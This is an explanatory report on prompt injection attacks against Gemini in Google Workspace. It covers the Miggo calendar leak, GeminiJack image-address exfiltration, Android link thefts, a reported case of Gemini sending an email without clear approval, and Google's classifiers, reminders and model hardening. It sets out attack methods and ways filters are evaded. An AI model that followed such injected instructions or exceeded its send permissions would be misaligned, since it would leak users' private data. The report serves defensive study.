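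The protection failed because the private setting belongs to an event and does not carry over when the information in it is copied elsewhere. Once Gemini copied the details into an event with default visibility, Calendar treated them like any other description. Maria could cause the same leak by pasting her notes into the wrong event, but in this case an outsider's text made Gemini copy them.

"Bypassed" is therefore a fair word when the attacker is in Ben's position, because he learns something that Maria used a privacy setting to keep from him. It is misleading if it suggests that the attacker could open private events directly or read the calendar of anyone they invited. The controls still worked against anyone who could see only free/busy information.

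Stricter access checks would not have stopped this attack. Miggo Security argues for systems that track where data came from and who intended an action. Such a system could detect that the text of an ordinary event came from private ones. A simpler fix would be to make events that Gemini creates private by default. This would have hidden the summary from Ben, but not from a guest or someone with full editing rights.

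### How strong the evidence is

The disclosure shows that the attack worked on an account that the researchers used as the target. Gemini followed a request in an invitation's description, wrote a summary that included private meetings, saved it in a new event and gave the prepared answer. According to Miggo, Google's security team confirmed the findings and mitigated the flaw. Google probably would not have confirmed an attack that did not work, so the mechanism is reasonably certain.

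The final step has less support because Miggo's post doesn't describe a second account opening the new event or give the sharing level of the calendar used in the test. Google's documentation shows that a colleague with access to event details could have read the description, but nothing in the documentation suggests that an outsider without such access could.

The researchers don't report a success rate for the attack. They don't say how often they tried it, how many wordings they needed or whether the same text worked every time, and they don't report tests on several accounts or model versions. A company therefore can't estimate how many of its calendars an attacker could have read.

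Neither Miggo nor the news reports mention any victims or criminal use of the technique. This is weak evidence that nobody used it, because a victim would have seen a harmless answer from Gemini and an event that looked like their own. A company could check for events from 2025 whose descriptions summarise other meetings, although the user or an attacker with editing rights may have deleted them.

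SiliconANGLE, SecurityWeek, TechRepublic and The Hacker News all report Miggo's findings and its account of Google's response, but none describes a test of its own, so their coverage adds no independent confirmation. Miggo doesn't explain what Google changed. From the disclosure alone, "mitigated" could mean that Google blocked this particular request, made all such requests less likely to succeed, or added a check before Gemini creates an event.

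## Leaks through outgoing email

The calendar leak works only if the user's settings already let the attacker see event details. For an email leak, the attacker needs only an address to receive the message that an injected instruction makes Gemini send. In the example of Maria's three meetings, the outsider Dmitri learned nothing from the new event because he had no access to her calendar. If Gemini had emailed him the same summary, he would have read about all three meetings, including the private one with the employment lawyer.

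Maria's company's limits on sharing calendars with outsiders would not help, because Dmitri never opens the calendar. She could not take the message back either. But the attack would normally leave better evidence than the calendar leak, because a copy in her Sent folder would show what left the account and which address received it.

The attacker needs Gemini to be able to send mail, which the calendar leak did not require. For most of 2025, the Gemini product closest to the mailbox could not do this.

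### Drafting, sending with approval and sending alone

In April 2025, Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail* listed drafting emails, suggesting replies and creating calendar events among the things the side panel could do, but it did not list sending emails. By September 2026, both the side panel and Gemini Enterprise could send emails, normally after the user approved them.

| Product | 2025 | Late 2026 |
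|---|---|---|
| "Help me write" in Gmail | Drafts text, which the user sends | The same |
| Gmail side panel | Drafts emails and suggests replies | Also sends, after the user confirms |
| Gemini Enterprise | No sending through the Gmail connector | Sends after the user clicks "Send" |
| Gemini app | Unclear | Unclear for the app itself; its agent Spark should ask before sending |
| Google Cloud's workplace agent | Not yet announced | Has its own email address; approval rules unclear |

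The workplace agent is the most likely of these to send email without approval, because an agent with its own email address and an ongoing goal is less useful if a person has to approve every message.

According to Google's help pages, as quoted in Workalizer's *Gemini Sent an Email Without Permission*, a post on a software vendor's blog, the Gemini app's Workspace extension can't create, draft or send email in personal accounts. The post also relays a user's complaint that the app sent one anyway. Gemini had prepared an email, the user asked for it in a format to copy and paste, and Gemini apparently took the request as approval and sent it. The incident involved no text from an outsider, and one complaint on a vendor's blog is weak evidence. But the mistake is plausible wherever the user approves by typing, because Gemini has to interpret a typed reply, which it doesn't have to do with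 a click on "Send".

Drafting is much safer than sending, since a draft stays in the mailbox until somebody sends it. It is also more widely available, through Gmail features that write or revise text without sending it. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*, detailed reply suggestions appear at the bottom of a thread for eligible Workspace plans and, in the United States, for personal accounts. Since July 2026, users can also revise a draft by typing an instruction in their own words, according to Google's *New refinement capabilities allow custom editing with Help me write in Gmail* (2026).

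A draft can still contribute to a leak if it replies to the outsider's own email. The outsider is already the recipient, so an injected instruction would only have to put private data in the draft, and the user would leak it by sending the draft without reading it closely. This is an inference from how replies work, and Google's test of email leaks did not include such a case.

### Google's simulated mailbox

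Google was studying email leaks while the Gmail panel could still only draft. In January 2025 its security researchers described a test in Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*. It uses a hypothetical assistant that can retrieve and send emails for a user, and each trial runs as follows:

1. The model receives an invented conversation in which the user has mentioned something private, such as a passport number or a social security number.
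2. The user asks for a summary of the latest email.
3. The assistant retrieves that email, which the attacker wrote, so the injected instruction enters the context alongside the private number.
4. If the model only summarises the email, the attack has failed. If it issues a tool call that sends the private information to the attacker's address, the attack has succeeded.

The user asks only for a summary, so Gemini has no legitimate reason to send anything. This makes the trials easy to score but leaves out more ambiguous cases. If the user had asked Gemini to reply to the email, sending a reply would have been correct, and the scorer would have had to judge whether it shared more than the user wanted.

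The private number is already in the chat, so the model can leak it with one wrong tool call, without first searching the mailbox. Stealing an old contract from a real account would take at least two calls, one to find the contract and one to send it. A success rate from this test therefore measures how readily a model passes on what is already in its context, but doesn't directly measure how readily it would search for something to steal.

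Google made the attacker's task harder in another respect. The attacker does not know what the conversation contains, and Google tests each malicious email on a varied set of conversations, so the same text has to extract whatever private detail each one contains. Google considers this more difficult than getting a generic bad answer out of a model, such as the poems that Martin and Yeung obtained in 2024.

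Google generates the emails automatically with search methods that revise the text according to how the model responds. The January post names three: Actor Critic, Beam Search and Tree of Attacks with Pruning. The first two use probability scores from the model under attack, while the third uses only the model's text output. Someone who emails a Workspace user sees neither the scores nor the output. But that person could practise on their own account, as Nassi and colleagues did, and would then have about as much information as the third method needs. Google wants its attacks to be as strong as possible because it believes that a model's success against weak attacks is little evidence of its security.

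The trial ends with the tool call, before any user could approve it. In today's side panel, the same call should produce a preview card showing a message to an unfamiliar address, and the data would leave only if the user confirmed. Google therefore measures how often an attack would reach the confirmation step, assuming nothing else in the product stops it first.

### Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and hardening

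In May 2025 Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory, published a much longer account, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. The researchers first attacked a Gemini model without added defences, then tested several defences against fixed attacks, and then against attacks adapted to those defences.

A fixed attack is prepared in advance and does not change when a defence is added, while an adaptive attack is revised to get past the defence. Suppose a filter stops 95 of 100 malicious emails written before the filter existed. On this fixed test, the filter looks 95% effective. But an attacker who can try emails against the filter will drop the 95 that were blocked and work on variations of the five that got through, so the test result is a poor guide to how many of the next hundred emails the filter will stop.

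In a summary published with the paper, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that simple defences substantially reduced the success rate of fixed attacks. Two defences that had done well, spotlighting and self-reflection, became much less effective once the attacks could adapt. Spotlighting marks retrieved text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. In self-reflection, the model checks its own response for signs of an attack.

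This comparison of defences, run on Gemini 2.0, used a calendar scenario, not the email one. The main lesson probably carries over, because adapting an attack doesn't depend on which tool the model misuses. The ranking of individual defences is less certain to carry over, because calendar entries and emails differ in length and in what content is normal.

The researchers also tested model hardening, in which they trained Gemini on successful injections from their automated attacks so that it would ignore the injected instruction and do what the user had asked. According to Google DeepMind, hardening lowered the attack success rate with little effect on ordinary tasks. Some attacks still succeeded, and DeepMind does not claim that any model is immune. Google has since described protection against these attacks as continuous work, not something it can "solve".

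For a Workspace customer, the main limitation is that the researchers tested the model, not the product. DeepMind recommends surrounding a hardened model with input and output checks and system-wide limits. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025) describes such layers around Gemini. An attack that succeeds against the model may fail against one of those layers. The test could also be too optimistic, because a real mailbox contains long threads, attachments and other distractions that an invented conversation may lack.

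### Scores for Gemini 3 and later

The May 2025 paper covers models that Google has since replaced several times. A model card, the short document a company publishes with a new model, would be the natural place for an updated figure. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared what four AI companies had published by late spring 2026 and found no prompt injection rate for Gemini 3.x. Google claimed greater resistance but gave no number.

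Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate safety report for the same model family, covers severe risks from a model's capabilities in four domains: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation. It also includes an exploratory look at misalignment. None of these categories covers an assistant that emails someone's passport number to a stranger.

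Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), the card for a model released in May 2026, includes safety scores that compare the model with its predecessor on content policy violations, the tone of its refusals and how often it refuses without good reason. These tests cover what the model tells the person using it. A model could score perfectly on all of them and still follow an instruction in an email to send a message to a certain address, because such an instruction usually asks for nothing that the content policy forbids.

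Google DeepMind's August model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, mentions work on resistance to jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get the model to break its rules. Progress on jailbreaks does not necessarily make the model better at resisting instructions in an outsider's email.

VentureBeat's comparison is too old to settle the question for the newest models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists three more Flash models between July and September 2026, and a card for Gemini 4 Argon last updated on 13 October. The comparison shows only that Google had given customers no figure for Gemini 3.x by the time the side panel was gaining the ability to send email.

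A new figure would not necessarily be comparable with the old one either. VentureBeat's examples from other companies show how much depends on the test:

- Anthropic reported that attackers hijacked its Claude Opus 4.8 model in a web browser in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For programming tasks, the figures were 7.03% and 2.09%.
- OpenAI gave its GPT-5.5 model a robustness score of 0.963 against attacks it already knew, in connections to outside services. The previous model had scored 0.998.
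- Meta tested its protective software on a public benchmark, where it cut successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75%.

If OpenAI's score is the share of attacks that the model withstood, then 0.963 means that 3.7% got through, up from 0.2%. OpenAI used known attacks, while Anthropic used attackers who adapted, so these results don't show that GPT-5.5 is safer than an unprotected Opus 4.8. That difference in attacks had a large effect in DeepMind's own results. To show progress since 2025 with a Gemini 4 figure, Google would have to run the same scenario with attacks of similar strength and state whether the product's safeguards were on.

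*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without the user noticing. Every model was hijacked at least once, so it is unlikely that any current model could safely send mail without other protection. The result doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed against Gemini in Workspace.

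### What a 1% success rate means

An attack with a low success rate can still be dangerous if the attacker can try many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63%. In general, with success rate *p* and *n* independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

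| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Cutting the attack's success rate from 1% to 0.1% means the attacker has to send ten times as many emails for the same chance of success. That is a real obstacle for someone who writes each email by hand, but it may not be for someone who sends them automatically.

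Real attempts are not independent, however, so an estimate that assumes independence can be too high or too low. If the model refuses an email because of its wording, it will probably refuse an identical copy too. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an email always works on one user in a hundred and never on the rest. The average success rate is still 1%, but sending 100 copies to one randomly chosen user has only a 1% chance of success, because the other 99 copies add nothing to the first. Sending one copy to each of 100 different users has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

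Google's test is closer to the second situation, since it tries each email on many different conversations. Its rates are best read as the share of users who would be affected if they all received the same email and asked for a summary. For example, suppose an attacker emails 10,000 people, and 2,000 of them ask Gemini to summarise the message. At a rate of 1%, Gemini would try to send private data for 20 of those users. Anyone assessing the risk to one executive, whom an attacker might target for weeks, needs the rate for repeated attempts on the same account instead.

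Anthropic's browser test shows how much the success rate per attempt can differ from the share of environments that are vulnerable. According to VentureBeat, the test made ten attempts in each of 129 web environments, or 1,290 in total, so a 0.5% success rate amounts to six or seven successes. These could all have occurred in one environment, which would make fewer than 1% of the environments vulnerable, or each in a different one, which would make about 5% vulnerable. Because the rate per attempt is the same in both cases, Anthropic also reports the share of environments where at least one attempt succeeded.

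Attackers who learn from their failures have a better chance of success than the formula gives, because each new email is more likely to work than the last. A private test account lets them do most of this learning before the victim receives anything.

An attempt also takes place only when the user asks something that makes Gemini load the email, so sending a hundred emails does not give the attacker a hundred attempts. A request to summarise the latest message loads one email, however many the attacker has sent. A long series of strange messages from one sender may also end up in the spam folder or lead the user to block the address. A failed attempt can be visible, for instance if Gemini shows a preview of a message that the user never asked for, and the user is then unlikely to approve the next one.

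### Attempts outside the laboratory

Google's researchers have found attempts to steal data by email through AI assistants on public websites, though not in Workspace. SecurityWeek reports that some sites contained hidden requests for any visiting AI system to collect information such as login details and send it to a given email address. Most attempts were crude. The researchers saw few signs of the more advanced techniques that security specialists published in 2025 and concluded that criminals had not yet adopted them on a large scale.

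Such text is easier to find on public websites than in private mailboxes. Google can scan the web for it, and anyone else can check the results, but only the recipient and the mail provider can see a malicious email. The findings show that some attackers have thought of using email, but give little indication of how many have tried it on Gmail users.

None of the attacks on Gemini by Martin and Yeung, Nassi and colleagues, and Miggo Security used outgoing email to leak private data. Nassi and colleagues came closest with their self-mailing worm, but they did not run that scenario.

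## Leaks of mail and meetings through web requests

Two earlier attacks on real Gemini products took mail and meeting data. They are easy to confuse with the calendar leak because they also began with an invitation, an email or a document. In both, Gemini put the data into a web address instead of creating an event or sending an email, and the victim's browser delivered the data by requesting that address.

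A web address can carry data to a server. The first part of the address names the server, and the browser sends it the rest as text when requesting the page. Search engines receive queries this way. An attacker who runs the server can log every request and read the text later. The page doesn't have to exist, because the server receives the text before it answers.

Web requests are a better way for an outsider to get data out than calendar events. Dmitri, the stranger who could not see Maria's calendar, would need only a server and a way to make her browser contact it. Researchers found that Gemini could trigger such a request by opening a link on the user's phone or by placing an image in an answer.

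### Six meeting titles and one email subject

Nassi and colleagues used the link. Among the many attacks in their 2025 study, they demonstrated two that stole Workspace data.

In the first attack, the researchers sent the user two calendar invitations with injected instructions in the titles. One affected how Gemini answered questions about the calendar, and the other affected what it did afterwards. When the user asked about his meetings, Gemini's answer included a web address that pointed to the researchers' server and contained the meeting titles. When the user said thanks, Gemini opened the address in the phone's browser, which sent the titles of six meetings to the server.

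The second theft needed only one email, with the injected instruction in its subject line. After the user asked about recent mail and then thanked Gemini, the browser requested a web address that contained the subject of another email. The instruction specified mail from a particular sender, so a real attacker would have to know or guess who writes to the victim.

The researchers rated both thefts as serious breaches of privacy, although the amounts of data were small. The server received no times, guests or descriptions for the meetings, and no text from the body of the email. The meetings were test entries with names such as "secret meeting", but the title of a real meeting can be enough to reveal a job interview or a medical appointment.

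The attacks worked only on Android, because Gemini needs the operating system's permission to start other apps. Like several other attacks in the study, they used a delay technique that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had published earlier, so no data would leak unless the user said something more to Gemini after an initial request, such as a question about the day's meetings.

An attentive user might have noticed the theft, since the web address appeared in Gemini's answer and the browser then opened, but by then the phone had already sent the request. Any such request also reveals the phone's IP address, which identifies its internet connection. In a separate experiment, Nassi and colleagues used the IP address to estimate the phone's location, without adding any private data to the web address.

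In a June 2025 statement on the study, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on Google's live products. Google also listed the measures it had taken in response, including user confirmation for sensitive actions and stricter handling of web addresses.

### GeminiJack

GeminiJack, which the security company Noma Security published on 8 December 2025, could take far more data and needed less from the user. It affected Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, a Google Cloud platform for building AI search into other products. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, a company chooses which sources the search may use, and the system can then draw on all of them for every question, which could include Gmail, Calendar and Docs together.

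SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* describes an example from Noma. An outsider shares a document about budgets that contains an injected instruction, without triggering a notification. Later an employee asks Gemini Enterprise for the company's budgets, and the search retrieves the outsider's document. Gemini answers the question but also follows the instruction. It searches the connected sources for a term the attacker chose, such as "salary" or "confidential", and adds the results to the address of an image on the attacker's server. When the employee's browser displays the answer, it requests the image from that address, which sends the data to the attacker's server.

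The image made this work without a click because browsers load images automatically. Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma, explains in TechNadu's *New AI-Native Threat* that Google did not filter the HTML (the code that tells a browser what to display) in Gemini's output. He had not tested how much data one web address could hold, but his team had extracted long emails.

The attacker chose the search terms, so the stolen data did not have to relate to the employee's question. The attack could steal only data that Gemini could search for that employee, so a finance director who triggered it would probably have leaked more than an intern.

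GeminiJack worked only when somebody ran a search on a subject close enough to the attacker's text for Gemini to retrieve it. The victim clicked no link and never had to open the planted document. Noma calls the attack "zero-click", and SecurityWeek reports that it required no user interaction, but SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* more accurately describes the trigger as a routine search. GeminiJack therefore resembles the "1/2-click" attacks of Nassi and colleagues, except that it did not need the second message that set off the Android thefts. In a large company, many employees might be able to find a shared document, so the attacker might not have had to wait long.

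The evidence for the attack is good. Noma filmed a successful theft, and Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate. But none of the reports gives a success rate, so it is unclear how reliably Gemini followed the planted text.

The outlets also disagree about when Google learned of the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine and SC Media give June 2025, SecurityWeek gives May, and TechNadu gives 6 May. According to SC Media, Google and Noma had resolved it by November, so the repair took roughly five or six months.

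Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search work with the systems that index and retrieve company data. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google also separated the two products, so they no longer share the same language model workflows. Noma wrote that the fix addressed the core issue, the confusion of instructions with content. But Levi told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details and that Noma did not know what Google had modified, so Noma's claim is hard to accept. Google may have closed this route without making Gemini much better at telling instructions from data.

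### How Google blocks images and links

Google already knew about leaks through image addresses. Rehberger had found one in NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about uploaded documents. *Google NotebookLM Data Exfiltration* (Willison) explains that a planted document could make the chatbot load an image whose address contained private data from elsewhere. *Google AI Studio data exfiltration demo* (Willison, August 2024) describes Rehberger's similar attack on Google's platform for trying out models. The user uploaded a set of employee reviews, one of which contained the injected instruction. Both attacks took data from uploaded files and did not involve a mailbox.

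On 13 June 2025 Google described its defence for the Gemini app and Gemini in Workspace. Before Gemini's answer appears, a filter blocks images with outside addresses from loading. Google concluded that EchoLeak, an image-based leak that Aim Security had found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, did not apply to Gemini. *The Trifecta*, from the security company Tenable, notes that Gemini no longer displayed outside images or handled links as it once had.

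However, Google's post did not cover Gemini Enterprise. At about the same time, in May or June, Noma reported GeminiJack, which used the route that Google said was closed in its other Gemini products. A Gemini Enterprise customer who read the post could easily have assumed that the protection applied there too.

Links are harder to deal with than images. The software security company Checkmarx points out that a link can leak data in the same way as an image, but only if the user clicks it. Google can block outside images without much loss to users, but an assistant that removed every link would be much less useful. Gemini therefore checks links against Google Safe Browsing, a service that identifies dangerous websites, and replaces links to them with the words "suspicious link removed". According to Google's instructions for administrators, Gemini also checks the files named in a request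 for suspicious links before it processes them. If it excludes any content, it tells the user that it did so for security reasons.

A site's reputation is an imperfect test for leaks because it shows whether Google considers the site dangerous. A link to a site with no bad record may still have private data in its URL.

Google seems to have added a more direct rule on Android. In a later test of the phone assistant for the security company SafeBreach, Or Yair, who co-wrote the 2025 study, put the injected instructions in message notifications. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) reports that Gemini refused to open sites that Safe Browsing rated as unsafe or did not recognise. It also appeared to refuse addresses on safe sites if they contained parameters, which are extra values that often follow the page name. The parameter rule is better suited to preventing leaks because it restricts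 what an address can carry, whatever the site's reputation.

Yair nevertheless got Gemini to open a Zoom meeting by exploiting its trust in a reputable site. He lists locating the phone and streaming video from it among the attacks that worked again, but not stealing meeting titles or email subjects. The rule on parameters may have prevented those thefts, though Yair doesn't report trying them. He informed Google in August 2025. In November, Google confirmed that it had stopped his attacks by improving its classifier, a separate model that labels content as safe or as a likely injection. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had used the attacks on real victims.

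In April 2026, Gavish listed address checks among Google's deterministic rules, which run outside the model and always give the same result for the same input. A central policy engine holds the rules' settings. When researchers report a new attack, Google can block its pattern by changing these settings, which is faster than retraining a model. However, this may do little against a variation that nobody has reported yet.

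Checks on Gemini's displayed answer also miss requests that Gemini makes while working on the answer. In 2025 Tenable got the browsing tool, which loads web pages for the model, to request a web address containing the user's saved information and location. According to Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool*, the protections against image leaks did not apply to this tool, and Gemini did not ask for confirmation before sending the data. Google has since fixed the flaw. Tenable did not extract mail or meeting data this way, but its finding suggests that Google has to check every part of Gemini that can contact an outside server.

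### Why these defences miss a calendar event

None of these checks would have caught the leak through a new calendar event, because the data stayed inside Google's own service as ordinary text in the event description, with no image to block or link to remove. Limiting Gemini to approved websites would not have stopped the leak either, because Gemini did not need to contact any outside website.

The dates fit this explanation. Google described its image and link defences in June 2025, and Miggo Security probably ran its test around July. If so, the calendar leak probably worked while those defences were running.

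A leak by outgoing email would avoid them for much the same reason. Gmail delivers the message, and the attacker's email address is not a web address that a browser would open. To prevent either kind of leak, Google has to limit when Gemini may create an event or send a message, what Gemini may include and who may receive it. This is a harder decision than blocking outside images, because few users would miss the images but many want Gemini to create events.

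An image leak also leaves less evidence in the account than a new event or a sent message. The planted email or document may still be there, but to find the stolen data, a company would have to search its web traffic records for the request, which, according to TechNadu, would look normal to traditional security tools.

### The disclosures compared

The table below includes two disclosures in which no private data left the account, and Google's email test, which used a simulated assistant and invented conversations.

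| Date | Finder | Product | Entry point | Data taken | Outbound channel | Did an event or email carry the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published September 2024 | Martin and Yeung | Gemini in Gmail, Slides and Drive | Email, speaker notes or shared file | None | None | No |
| Published January 2025 | Google | Simulated email assistant | Email | Invented private details | Outgoing email | Yes, an email, but only in simulation |
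| Reported February 2025 | Nassi and colleagues | Gemini mobile app on Android | Two invitations | Six meeting titles | Web address opened in the phone's browser | No |
| Reported February 2025 | Nassi and colleagues | Gemini mobile app on Android | Email | One email subject | Web address opened in the phone's browser | No |
| Reported May or June 2025, published December 2025 | Noma Security | Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search | Email, invitation or document | Emails, with calendar entries and documents also within reach | Image address requested by the browser | No |
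| Reported July 2025 | Figueroa | Gemini's message summaries in Gmail | Email | None | None | No |
| Reported August 2025, published June 2026 | SafeBreach | Gemini voice assistant on Android | Message notification | Approximate location and live video | Web address and Zoom meeting opened on the phone | No |
| Published January 2026 | Miggo Security | Gemini with Google Calendar, exact product not stated | Invitation | Summary of a day's meetings, including private ones | New calendar event | Yes, an event |

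## Google's filters and model training against injected instructions

Blocking images and links stops data on its way out. Google also tries to stop the attack earlier by keeping Gemini from following the outsider's text. A classifier scans the retrieved content, Google's software adds reminders around it, and then a model trained to resist injected instructions reads it.

### Classifiers on incoming content

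If Maria asks Gemini to summarise five emails, the classifier checks them for malicious instructions. Gemini leaves out any email in which the classifier finds them, and if all five are malicious, it gives no answer. Google described this scheme in June 2025, when it was still rolling the classifiers out. It had built them from a catalogue of attacks that outside researchers helped compile.

Gemini notifies Maria when it leaves something out. According to Google's help page for users, it may also refuse to summarise a set of messages because one is malicious, so a stranger whose attack fails can still prevent her from getting the summary.

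Google also says in the June 2025 post that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That figure is for Gmail's ordinary mail filter and can't be used to estimate how many injected instructions get through, since these can arrive in a normal-looking message from a reputable address.

Classifiers can raise false alarms. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a test in which Google DeepMind researchers combined 1,000 spam emails, none containing an injected instruction, with ten different user requests. Their classifier wrongly flagged 31% of the cases with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 82% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers had used a model trained to detect unsafe content in general, and they suspected that spam resembled the content it had learned to detect. The classifiers Google built for Workspace should do much better, but Google gives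 no false alarm rate for them.

Even a low false-alarm rate causes problems when attacks are rare. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injected instruction, and a classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of harmless emails. It would flag about 101 of every 10,000 emails, and at most one of those would be an attack. Google could reduce false alarms by setting the classifier to flag only clearer cases, but it would then miss more attacks.

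According to *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google*, an attacker can get past filters by disguising or rewording the injected instructions. A classifier that is a language model is also open to injection, because it has to read the attacker's text.

DeepMind tested one design that largely avoids this weakness. The classifier sees only the user's request and Gemini's proposed response, not the retrieved email, and checks whether the response makes sense given the request. If Maria asks for a summary and Gemini is about to send an email, the classifier can flag the action without seeing what the outsider wrote. This was the strongest of the eight defences DeepMind tested against adaptive attacks, and the best attack against it succeeded in only 3% of cases. It is less useful when the attacker wants nearly the same action as the user, such as forwarding an email but to a different address. DeepMind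 didn't measure how often it would block legitimate actions.

### Reminders around the content

Content that the classifier lets through enters Gemini's context. Google surrounds it with reminders for the model to do the user's task and ignore any commands in the content, a technique it calls "security thought reinforcement". The reminders don't remove an injected instruction, so it is still in the context when the model answers.

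The position of a reminder to the model can matter more than its wording. When DeepMind's researchers put a description of prompt injection in Gemini 1.5 Flash's standing instructions, before the malicious email, the attack success rate stayed at about 98%. Putting the description after the email reduced the rate to 63%, and adding an example of the correct behaviour reduced it to 20%. But reminders placed after the email also made Gemini worse at summarising harmless emails, with the quality score falling from 0.29 to as low as 0.12.

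Google doesn't publish the wording of its own reminders or measure their effect separately. In DeepMind's later test on Gemini 2.0, the most effective reminder was an instruction not to reveal the user's private information. With it in place, the best adaptive attack succeeded about 11% of the time. An assistant in daily use would need exceptions to such a rule, because a user may want Gemini to send a passport number to a travel agent.

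The model may also ignore the reminders. The summary of Lidzborski's talk quotes him calling this layer of defence "absolutely not perfect". In November 2026, Google wrote that system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, cannot solve prompt injection on their own.

### Model hardening

Hardening trains Gemini to carry out only the user's request, even with an injected instruction in its context. DeepMind built the training data for Gemini 2.5 in three steps:

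1. The researchers created varied conversations in which Gemini used tools such as email and document search, and included invented private details.
2. They used automated attacks to find injected instructions that made Gemini leak those details.
3. They ran the successful attacks again with the strict reminder in place and kept the responses in which Gemini did only what the user had asked.

They then trained the model to give those responses without the reminder, and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses.

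*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that the strongest attack method succeeded in 54% of cases against Gemini 2.5's email tool, down from almost 100% with Gemini 2.0. For the calendar tool, which the researchers had left out of the training data, the rate fell only from 100% to 95%. They report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average fall in percentage points. Much of that fall came from a method that adds meaningless strings of words. For the two methods that use normal language, the average fall was about 29 points.

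The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks written for Gemini 2.0, and the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's resistance if they had relied on this fixed test alone.

A newer model isn't necessarily safer. Some of the more capable models were easier to attack because they were better at following instructions, including the attacker's. Training can only use attacks that the developers know about or can generate, and Google DeepMind cannot say how well it protects against other attacks. DeepMind says it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

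### The April 2026 update cycle

Google has to keep updating these defences as researchers and attackers find new methods. Gavish described the process on 2 April 2026. Google hasn't explained how it handled Miggo Security's calendar attack, but a report like that would go through the following steps:

1. **Discovery.** Google learns of the attack. Besides outside researchers, it relies on its own staff acting as attackers, automated tests that repeatedly revise attacks, and public disclosures. It also invites researchers to live events where they can attack unreleased features.
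2. **Cataloguing.** Staff reproduce the attack, check whether they already know it, record its method and effect, and make someone responsible for it.
3. **Variants.** A system called Simula generates synthetic versions. For the calendar attack, these might use different wording or arrive by email.
4. **Updates.** Google retrains its classifiers on some of the new examples and keeps the rest for testing. It also revises the instructions for defences that use a language model, hardens Gemini and adjusts fixed rules.
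5. **Comparison.** Google simulates attacks on Workspace apps such as Gmail and Docs with the changed defence on and off.

The third step can turn one report into many training examples, but the variants may all miss the same kind of attack. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) describes a framework called Simula, presumably the same one. A model divides a subject into factors and splits each factor into finer categories, and the system generates examples from those categories. Finer categories give more control over what the data covers, but the model may leave out a category at any split.

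Tone might be one factor for injected instructions. If the categories for tone included threats and fake system warnings but not polite everyday requests, generating more data would not fill the gap. Testing on the examples Google held out might not reveal the gap either, because they come from the same synthetic data.

Gavish reports that the new workflow has "boosted synthetic data generation by 75%". He doesn't say whether this refers to speed or volume, or what the starting point was. Either way, the figure measures how much training material Google can produce, not how many attacks it stops. If Google went from 10,000 examples to 17,500 but the new ones closely resembled the old ones, the classifier might be no better.

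The on/off comparison could show how much protection a defence adds, since Google would run the same attacks both times, but Gavish publishes none of the results. He writes that hardening has lowered the attack success rate but doesn't give the rate before or after. He also gives no rate for any single defence or for all of them together, no breakdown by app, and no figure for the share of attacks that the classifiers miss.

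It is also unclear whether Google adapts the attacks to each new defence before making the comparison. The simulations Gavish describes use the newly generated attacks and a standard set of test material. That makes results easier to compare over time, but if the attacks stay fixed, the comparison could be as misleading as DeepMind's fixed test of Gemini 2.5.

### The November 2026 checks and their scope

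In November 2026, Google described additional checks for a version of Gemini that browses websites, runs code and carries out multi-step tasks. Classifiers scan search results, web pages, emails and files before they reach the planner, the part of Gemini that decides what to do next. As Gemini reads the content, other checks inside the model look for signs of injected instructions.

Scanning content before it reaches the planner is important in a long task. If Gemini reads a malicious email in the second of twenty steps, it may act on the email before its final answer is checked. Google acknowledges that "no detector catches every injection attempt", so it adds fixed rules for outgoing links.

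The description most likely covers only the agent in the Gemini app. That agent can read Workspace data, as in the electricity bill example, but much of the description concerns a cloud browser and running code, and Google never mentions the Gemini panels inside Gmail, Docs or other Workspace apps. The panels may use the same classifiers, but after GeminiJack, customers have reason not to assume that a defence in one Gemini product also protects another.

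Google said its June 2025 defences covered both Workspace and the Gemini app. According to The Decoder, Google also said that its defences against the 2025 invitation attacks, including a new classifier, were active in all Gemini applications.

Google's help page for administrators is more specific. It lists the Gemini app and Gemini in Gmail, the Docs editors, Drive and Chat, but not Calendar. The omission may only reflect where users can open Gemini, and the Gmail panel can read calendar events anyway, but it is still unclear whether the classifiers scan event descriptions.

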